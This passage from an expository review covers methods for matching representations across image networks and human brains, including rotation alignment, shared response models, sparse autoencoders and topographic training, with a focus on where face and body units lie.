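Suppose the colleague's new network has no face unit. A rotation can still locate its information about faces. In the original layer of the four-photograph example, the direction for faces is w = (1, 0). Procrustes analysis, given the same unlabelled photographs for both versions, would recover the 45-degree rotation. Applying that rotation to w gives (1, −1)/√2 as the direction for faces in the new layer. The face now scores (2.8 + 2.8)/√2 = 4, the headless body 0, the whole person 4 and the house 0, as in the original.

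Nobody had to label any pictures for the second network, but the photographs used to find the rotation do need to include faces and bodies separately. If they were all of houses and whole people, the face and body units would always have equal activations, and there would be no way to tell from the photographs which was which.

Brain researchers have the same problem with volunteers, whose voxels don't correspond exactly even after their brains have been lined up anatomically. Hyperalignment rotates each person's responses until they agree as closely as possible with a common template. The shared response model is a close relative that also reduces the number of dimensions. It approximates each table of responses as

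Xᵢ ≈ SWᵢ, with WᵢWᵢᵀ = I,

where S has a row for each photograph and a few dozen columns, say, shared by everyone, and Wᵢ translates those columns into person i's voxels. With networks in place of people, a researcher could train a face probe once on S, giving a direction w, and then use Wᵢᵀw as the face direction in network i.

The columns of S are as arbitrary as the axes of a residual stream, because rotating S and undoing the rotation in every Wᵢ fits the data equally well. The model can therefore show that several networks share information about faces even when no column of S looks like a face unit.

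Such shared dimensions seem to exist. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different designs, tasks and training pictures. The many that recurred across networks also matched the brain best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain. Ten dimensions are enough for broad distinctions, such as faces against scenes, but surely not for telling thousands of people apart. That took around 150 components in the network studied by Parde and colleagues. So the result probably applies more to the category "face" than to individuals.

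A more ambitious and influential claim is that large networks trained on varied data converge on the same representation of the world, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, reports that researchers have aligned a text network with an image network without matched examples, but that much follow-up work disputes the general claim. If the claim held for individual people, one could use a language model's representation of a woman to find the direction that represents her in an image network. Convergence only on general categories such as animals and furniture wouldn't be enough.

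### Asking whether two pictures share a component

Methods that ignore rotation discard information about a representation's axes, and one-to-one matching fails when a unit has no single counterpart in the other network. Marvi and colleagues designed Sparse Component Alignment (SCA) to avoid both problems. It builds on the decomposition described earlier, in which NMF splits a network's activations, or a brain's responses, into 20 components.

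The researchers decompose the table with NMF and note each photograph's strongest component. They then make a new table with a row and a column for every photograph. An entry is 1 if the two photographs have the same strongest component and 0 otherwise. They repeat this for 50 runs of NMF and average the new tables, so an entry of 0.9 means the two photographs shared their strongest component in 45 of the runs. They do the same for the other system, then correlate the two averaged tables, counting each pair of photographs once.

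Suppose a network's strongest component is number 7 for two portraits and number 12 for a swimmer, while the brain's is number 3 for the portraits and number 15 for the swimmer. Both tables then have a 1 for the pair of portraits and a 0 for each portrait paired with the swimmer. The tables don't record the component numbers, so the comparison doesn't require matching the network's components to the brain's. The SCA score still depends on the axes. In simulated data, rotating them lowered the score, while RSA still showed a close match.

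Marvi's team compared a trained AlexNet with three pathways in four people's brains: the ventral pathway on the underside, the lateral one on the side and the dorsal one towards the top.

| Method | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The methods use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. The dorsal pathway scores highest under regression, which is odd for a network trained to recognise objects, because that pathway mainly helps to guide actions. The ventral pathway's score is about 1.6 times the lateral pathway's under RSA and 4 times under SCA. The lateral and dorsal scores for SCA were close to those of an untrained network. The lateral pathway includes the EBA, so a network that matches the brain's way of grouping pictures of faces may still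 do badly with bodies and actions.

The team concludes that the units of such networks are tuned along axes similar to those of the ventral pathway. Another of its measures, which paired the components of network and brain one to one and correlated each pair, gives this less support. The match was only modest for every pathway. The two systems may group many of the same photographs together without having the same components.

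SCA also discards everything except the strongest component, which matters for photographs of people. If a whole person gives a strength of 1.0 on the face component and 0.9 on the body component, SCA treats the photograph like a portrait. A small shift towards the body component would group it with headless bodies instead. Since the score covers all kinds of photograph, a high score could come mostly from scenes and food. Calculating it only for pairs that include a face, and then only for pairs that include a body, would be more informative here.

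### One dictionary for several networks

The methods so far compare whole layers. *Rosetta Neurons*, a 2023 paper by Amil Dravid and colleagues, looks for individual units that recur across a collection of image networks, including some that generate pictures. The method compares the units' activation maps across many pictures and keeps two units if each is among the other's closest matches. A face unit matched across every network would have maps that are active on the same faces in the same places, which is stronger evidence of a match than a similar average response.

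Matching units this way only works for concepts that line up with single units. If the second network had the two rotated units from the start of this section, the face unit would correlate at 0.71 with new unit 1, which responds as strongly to bodies as to faces. It would be wrong to call new unit 1 a face unit, but a cutoff strict enough to reject it would leave no match in the second network, even though that network's information about faces is intact.

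Universal sparse autoencoders, which Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025, get around this by matching directions. Every network has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one list of feature activations, z. At each training step, one network's activations produce z, and the decoders then have to rebuild the activations of all the networks from it. Roughly, training minimises

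‖a₁ − D₁z‖² + ‖a₂ − D₂z‖² + …,

where aⱼ is network j's activation vector and the columns of Dⱼ are the features' directions in that network. Feature 17 then has the same number everywhere by construction. If it is active for faces, the 17th column of each Dⱼ is a candidate for the face direction in network j.

A shared feature is only a candidate match, because the shared dictionary captures what tends to happen in different networks at the same time. Suppose all the training pictures with people were taken on streets, and that network 1 represents only the people and network 2 only the streets. One feature could rebuild both sets of activations, and a researcher who examined it in network 1 would wrongly conclude that network 2 has a direction for people. Methods that pair units by correlation have the same weakness. Running Klotz's edited photographs, in which the person is erased and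 the street is left alone, through each network separately would expose the mistake. Training may also leave out a feature that only one network has, because including it does little to reduce the total error, and use its place in the dictionary for a more widely shared feature.

### Features matched to voxels

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched SAE features directly to the brain. They trained an SAE on each layer of six image networks and computed the features' activations on the photographs the eight people in the NSD had seen. They then matched each voxel with the feature whose activations were most similar to its responses across those photographs. They had first put the activations and responses on the same scale, so the similarity is in effect a correlation.

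The best match for any voxel had a correlation of 0.762, but the average was 0.243, so a typical voxel's feature accounts for about 6% of the variation in its responses. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the scans. Luck alone doesn't explain the matches. A search through all the layers of one CLIP network covers around 150,000 features, and with 9,000 photographs the best of that many unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.05.

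For CLIP's last layer, Mao's team took the features that best matched voxels in the FFA and the EBA, then found the five photographs from other collections that activated each feature most. The photographs showed faces for the FFA's features and bodies for the EBA's. This suggests a quick way to find a network's face features, using brain scans in place of a localizer. But five photographs can't show whether a feature responds to bodies rather than to sport or bare skin. The team also computed the similarities before the step that sets most features to zero, so they matched the voxels to directions, and the sparse features built on those directions may behave differently.

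Because each voxel picks its own best feature, a feature that matches no voxel never appears in the result. A study from York University in Canada, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, shows how much such a one-way comparison can miss. According to WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026), image networks predicted the responses of recorded nerve cells to 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic pictures fairly well, but many of the networks' features were much harder to predict from the nerve cells.

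SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* quotes Kohitij Kar, the study's senior author, as saying that the imbalance does not appear when the cells of two brains are compared. Those cells are also only samples, since no experiment can record all of a brain's cells, so this is evidence against the explanation that the missing features are in cells nobody recorded.

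The pictures included faces, but neither account gives separate results for them. To check whether a network's face units correspond to the brain's face cells, researchers could run both tests on those units alone. If the units predicted the cells well but the cells predicted only half of the units, the other half would be responding to something in the pictures that the recorded face cells do not encode.

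## Can a network be trained so that its face and body units lie together?

The methods described so far work with a network's units in whatever order training leaves them. Researchers can also build a topographic network, in which each unit has a fixed position on a flat sheet, like a nerve cell on the surface of the brain. Training penalises long connections, or neighbouring units that respond differently. If face units gather in one patch and body units in another beside it, a researcher can look for both on a map.

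### Putting distance into the training goal

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, trained a ResNet-18 to minimise

task loss + α × (spatial loss, summed over layers).

The task loss makes the network learn something useful about pictures. Here it needed no labels and compared distorted versions of photographs, much like the task Prince and colleagues used. The spatial loss of a layer is

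SL = 1 − corr(r, D), where D = 1/(d + 1).

For each pair of nearby units, d is their distance on the sheet, and r is the correlation between their activations across pictures. D is larger for closer pairs. The spatial loss is 0 if r is perfectly correlated with D, and it approaches 2 if the most distant pairs have the most similar activations. The weight α sets how heavily the spatial loss counts relative to the task loss.

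Here are three invented units in a row, with B one step from A and C two steps further on:

| Pair | Distance | D | r early in training | r late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spatial loss | | | 1.93 | 0 |

The units never move. Training changes their weights until A responds like B, its neighbour, instead of like C.

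An earlier version of the loss was the average of |r − D|, which is low only if each correlation r is close to D. On a sheet where all units lie 0.1 apart, D is 0.91 for every pair, so a low loss requires all the units to respond almost identically. Margalit and colleagues found that units did respond this way in layers with short distances, so they adopted the relative version.

### Face patches first, then bodies

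This line of work began with faces. In *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography ...*, Lee and DiCarlo (2019) gave the units of AlexNet's fc6 layer random positions on a sheet. They penalised the network when the similarity between units departed from a curve fitted to macaque recordings. Face-selective units formed clusters in the trained networks. The researchers divided the sheet into half-millimetre squares and calculated the percentage of face-selective units in each. This percentage fell with distance from the square where it was highest, much as it does around a face patch in a macaque.

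Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks ...*, also found connections between the patches in different layers. The patches formed when the training pictures were naturalistic, across a range of such pictures, but not when they were highly unnatural. Later papers disagree about whether this team looked at bodies. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* reports that the team tested no category besides faces, while Margalit and colleagues credit the team with a measure of how close face and body regions lie.

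A network trained to make neighbours respond alike will naturally have clusters of similar units. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, object that this imposes the organisation instead of explaining it. They penalised connections instead, adding up

D²W² / (1 + W²)

over all connections, where D is now the length of a connection and W its weight. Doubling the length quadruples the cost. The cost also grows with the weight but levels off, so a strong connection is expensive only if it is long.

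Their network had three layers of 32 × 32 positions, which received their input from an ordinary image network. It learned to recognise 100 people, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene, but bodies were not among the categories. Clusters formed for all three groups. With the wiring penalty alone, the clusters were weak. They became strong only when the researchers also required all connections from one layer to the next to be positive. Neighbours that receive positive input from the same places tend to respond alike, so the similarity came from the wiring rather than the loss.

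Margalit and colleagues tested bodies using the fLoc localizer on a late layer. They smoothed the map of t values, applied a threshold and counted each connected region of at least 100 square millimetres as a patch. The patches did not differ significantly in number or size from those on the underside of the brain in the eight NSD participants.

To measure whether face-selective and body-selective units lay together, they divided the sheet into squares 10 millimetres wide and compared the shares of the two kinds across the squares. The resulting score is 1 if the two shares rise and fall together, 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 0 if one is high wherever the other is low.

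| | Human brains | Topographic network |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and bodies | 0.66–0.72 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Faces and places | 0.40–0.45 | 0.14–0.26 |

So face and body units lay together about as much as they do in people. Face and place units were further apart than in people, and the network had patches for objects, which the human maps lacked. Without the spatial loss, the score was no higher for faces and bodies than for faces and places. A version of Blauch's network trained on ImageNet scored 0.52 for faces and bodies, close to the score for no relationship, so penalizing long connections doesn't automatically put face and body units side by side.

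This success concerns the underside of the brain. Cortinovis reports in a doctoral thesis that topographic models reproduce aspects of the organisation there but consistently fail to account for how the side of the brain, where the EBA lies, is organised around actions.

### What the layout costs

Training with the spatial loss makes a network worse at its task. In Margalit's networks, a classifier trained on the final layer labelled 43.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 48.5% for the same design without the spatial loss. Setting α too high also damaged the maps.

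In image networks that repeat each unit across the picture, the copies share weights, so changing one unit to suit its neighbours also changes its copies elsewhere on the sheet. Margalit's team worked around this problem by first taking a trained network and swapping its units' positions until neighbours responded alike to striped patterns. They then kept the positions and trained new weights from scratch.

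Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) dropped shared weights altogether in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation and human visual behaviour*. Each unit in their network, the All-TNN, has its own weights, and a training penalty rises when neighbouring units' weights differ. The last layer developed clusters for faces, tools and scenes (they did not test bodies). Accuracy on Ecoset's 565 categories was 36.0% with a penalty of intermediate strength, 36.9% without the penalty, and 43.2% for an ordinary network with shared weights. Giving up shared weights therefore accounted for 6.3 of the 7.2 percentage points lost, and the penalty for the other 0.9.

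In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) use a loss term that works with more network designs. They arrange a layer's weights on a sheet, blur the sheet, and train the network to keep the original similar to the blurred copy. In a simplified version, if the weights from one input to six units in a row are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, averaging each group of three changes nothing, and the similarity is 1. If the weights are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, averaging gives ⅔ for the first three units and ⅓ for the others, and the similarity falls to 0.75.

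In one of their image networks, which was trained with labels, the maps for faces and bodies had a similarity of 0.79, while those for faces and scenes had a similarity of −0.41. By contrast, Margalit's team got no patches when they replaced their label-free task with labelled training and left the spatial loss unchanged. Labels evidently don't prevent patches from forming, but whether patches form may depend on the combination of task and loss.

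| | What the added cost penalises | Clusters reported | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blauch and colleagues | Long connections | Faces, objects, scenes | Very small |
| Margalit and colleagues | Similarity that doesn't fall with distance | Faces, bodies, places, characters, objects | 48.5% to 43.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | Different weights in neighbours | Faces, tools, scenes | 36.9% to 36.0% |
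| Deb and colleagues | Weights that differ from a blurred copy | Faces, bodies, scenes | 3% drop, or 25% at the strongest setting |

In a matched comparison, Deb and colleagues reported a 6% drop for Margalit's design, twice the drop for their own, although the two designs used different training tasks.

### Sheets for language

*Topoformer* (2025) brought the idea to language models by restricting connections to nearby units inside a transformer, and used eight tests of meaning and grammar to interpret the resulting maps. Deb and colleagues applied their blurring penalty to two small language models. They applied it to units inside the transformer blocks rather than to the residual stream, because earlier work suggested that those units store knowledge. The models did about as well as ordinary ones, or slightly worse, on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

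The units in these models clustered by how far back in the text a word could still affect them. This map doesn't help locate units that represent people. A localizer for people would need sentences about people and matched sentences about other things. The grammar test also can't show whether the models lost any facts about individuals because of the layout, since a model can choose the right verb form without identifying whom the sentence is about.

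*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) puts vision, hearing and language on one continuous sheet. The researchers searched it for clusters that neuroscientists had not described, then confirmed in people that the brain has clusters selective for animals and for natural landscapes. This is probably the best argument so far for giving a model a spatial layout, because the researchers used the map to decide where to look for something that no standard localizer tests.

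### What a map adds within one network

Researchers still need a localizer to find the face patch, because the sheet groups similar units together but doesn't show which category they respond to. Once found, the patch is easy to describe and to switch off. Blauch and colleagues centred a circle on the peak of face selectivity and set the 20% of units inside it to zero. This impaired face recognition most, but it also significantly impaired object and scene recognition.

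They then switched off the same number of the most face-selective units, wherever those units lay, and got similar results, so the circle worked but wasn't needed. Unlike a surgeon, a program can switch off 200 scattered units as easily as 200 adjacent ones. Choosing units from a list can also be more precise where patches meet. Face and body units share the same squares in Margalit's network, which makes it more like the brain, but a circle drawn around the face units will remove body units too.

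Units outside the face cluster also carry information about faces. Blauch's team trained classifiers on small circular groups of neighbouring units across the sheet. The classifiers distinguished between people well above chance for every group, including those far from the face cluster.

Maps are more useful for showing which units duplicate one another. When Lu and colleagues removed a quarter of the units from areas where neighbours preferred similar edge orientations, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.1%. It fell to 10.2% when they removed a quarter from areas with varied preferences. Deb and colleagues also found that their networks lost less accuracy than ordinary networks when small weights were removed. They say the layout improves interpretability too, but they measured accuracy, compression and resemblance to the brain, and did not test whether the units were easier to describe or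 their responses easier to predict.

### The patch moves in the next network

A layout does not solve the location problem, because the face patch does not always form in the same place. In Blauch's networks, clusters formed whatever the random starting weights, but their arrangement varied. *What shapes the topography of high-level visual cortex?* (2025), a post by Blauch about later work, says that in spatially constrained networks generally, "selectivity moves around" when the random start changes.

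This is because the cost depends only on distances, and turning a square sheet by 90 degrees or reflecting it leaves every distance the same. The cost can therefore be equally low with a face patch in the top left corner or the bottom right. Reordering units in an ordinary layer creates a similar problem, but it is milder here because neighbouring units move together. If face and body patches reliably form side by side, finding one narrows the search for the other.

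To explain what fixes the map's position in the brain, Blauch and colleagues mention the proposal that face areas develop where input from the centre of the visual field arrives, and scene areas where input from the edges does. Connections to areas outside vision may also affect where these areas develop. In a network with similar fixed inputs, the face patch might form in a more predictable place. Until someone has shown this for a given design, a researcher with a second network has to run the localizer again or match the two networks by their activations.

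Units can also be arranged after training, by placing those with similar responses together. As Deb and colleagues point out, this leaves the network's representations unchanged. The map can make patterns easier to see, but all its information was already in the activations.

### A patch of what?

Training with a spatial loss changes what the units respond to. When Margalit and colleagues paired each unit with a single voxel, their topographic network matched the brain better than networks trained without the spatial loss, but regressions that could combine units showed no such difference. A better match doesn't establish what a patch represents. The team also generated images that activated each part of the sheet as strongly as possible, and their subjective impression was that the images for face regions often contained round objects resembling eyes. These regions may therefore respond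 to eye-like shapes rather than to faces as such, an ambiguity that also affects face units in ordinary networks.

A patch of hundreds of units that pass the localizer is not necessarily stronger evidence than a single unit, because training made neighbouring units respond alike. If one unit responds to round, dark spots rather than to faces, its neighbours probably do too, and they will all pass the localizer. A patch therefore needs the same checks as a single unit, including its responses to clocks, dogs and headless bodies.

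The duplication also leaves less room for differences within a category. Margalit's team estimated that 27.8 independent patterns account for most of the variation in the late layer without the spatial loss and 13.2 with it, close to the 16.7 they measured in people. This estimate gives little weight to faint patterns, which may still be useful, so it isn't a limit on how many faces the layer can distinguish. Still, identity took about 150 components in the network that Parde and colleagues studied, so a smooth sheet may be better for finding faces in general than for finding one woman's face. Training a topographic network to recognise thousands of people would be a good test.
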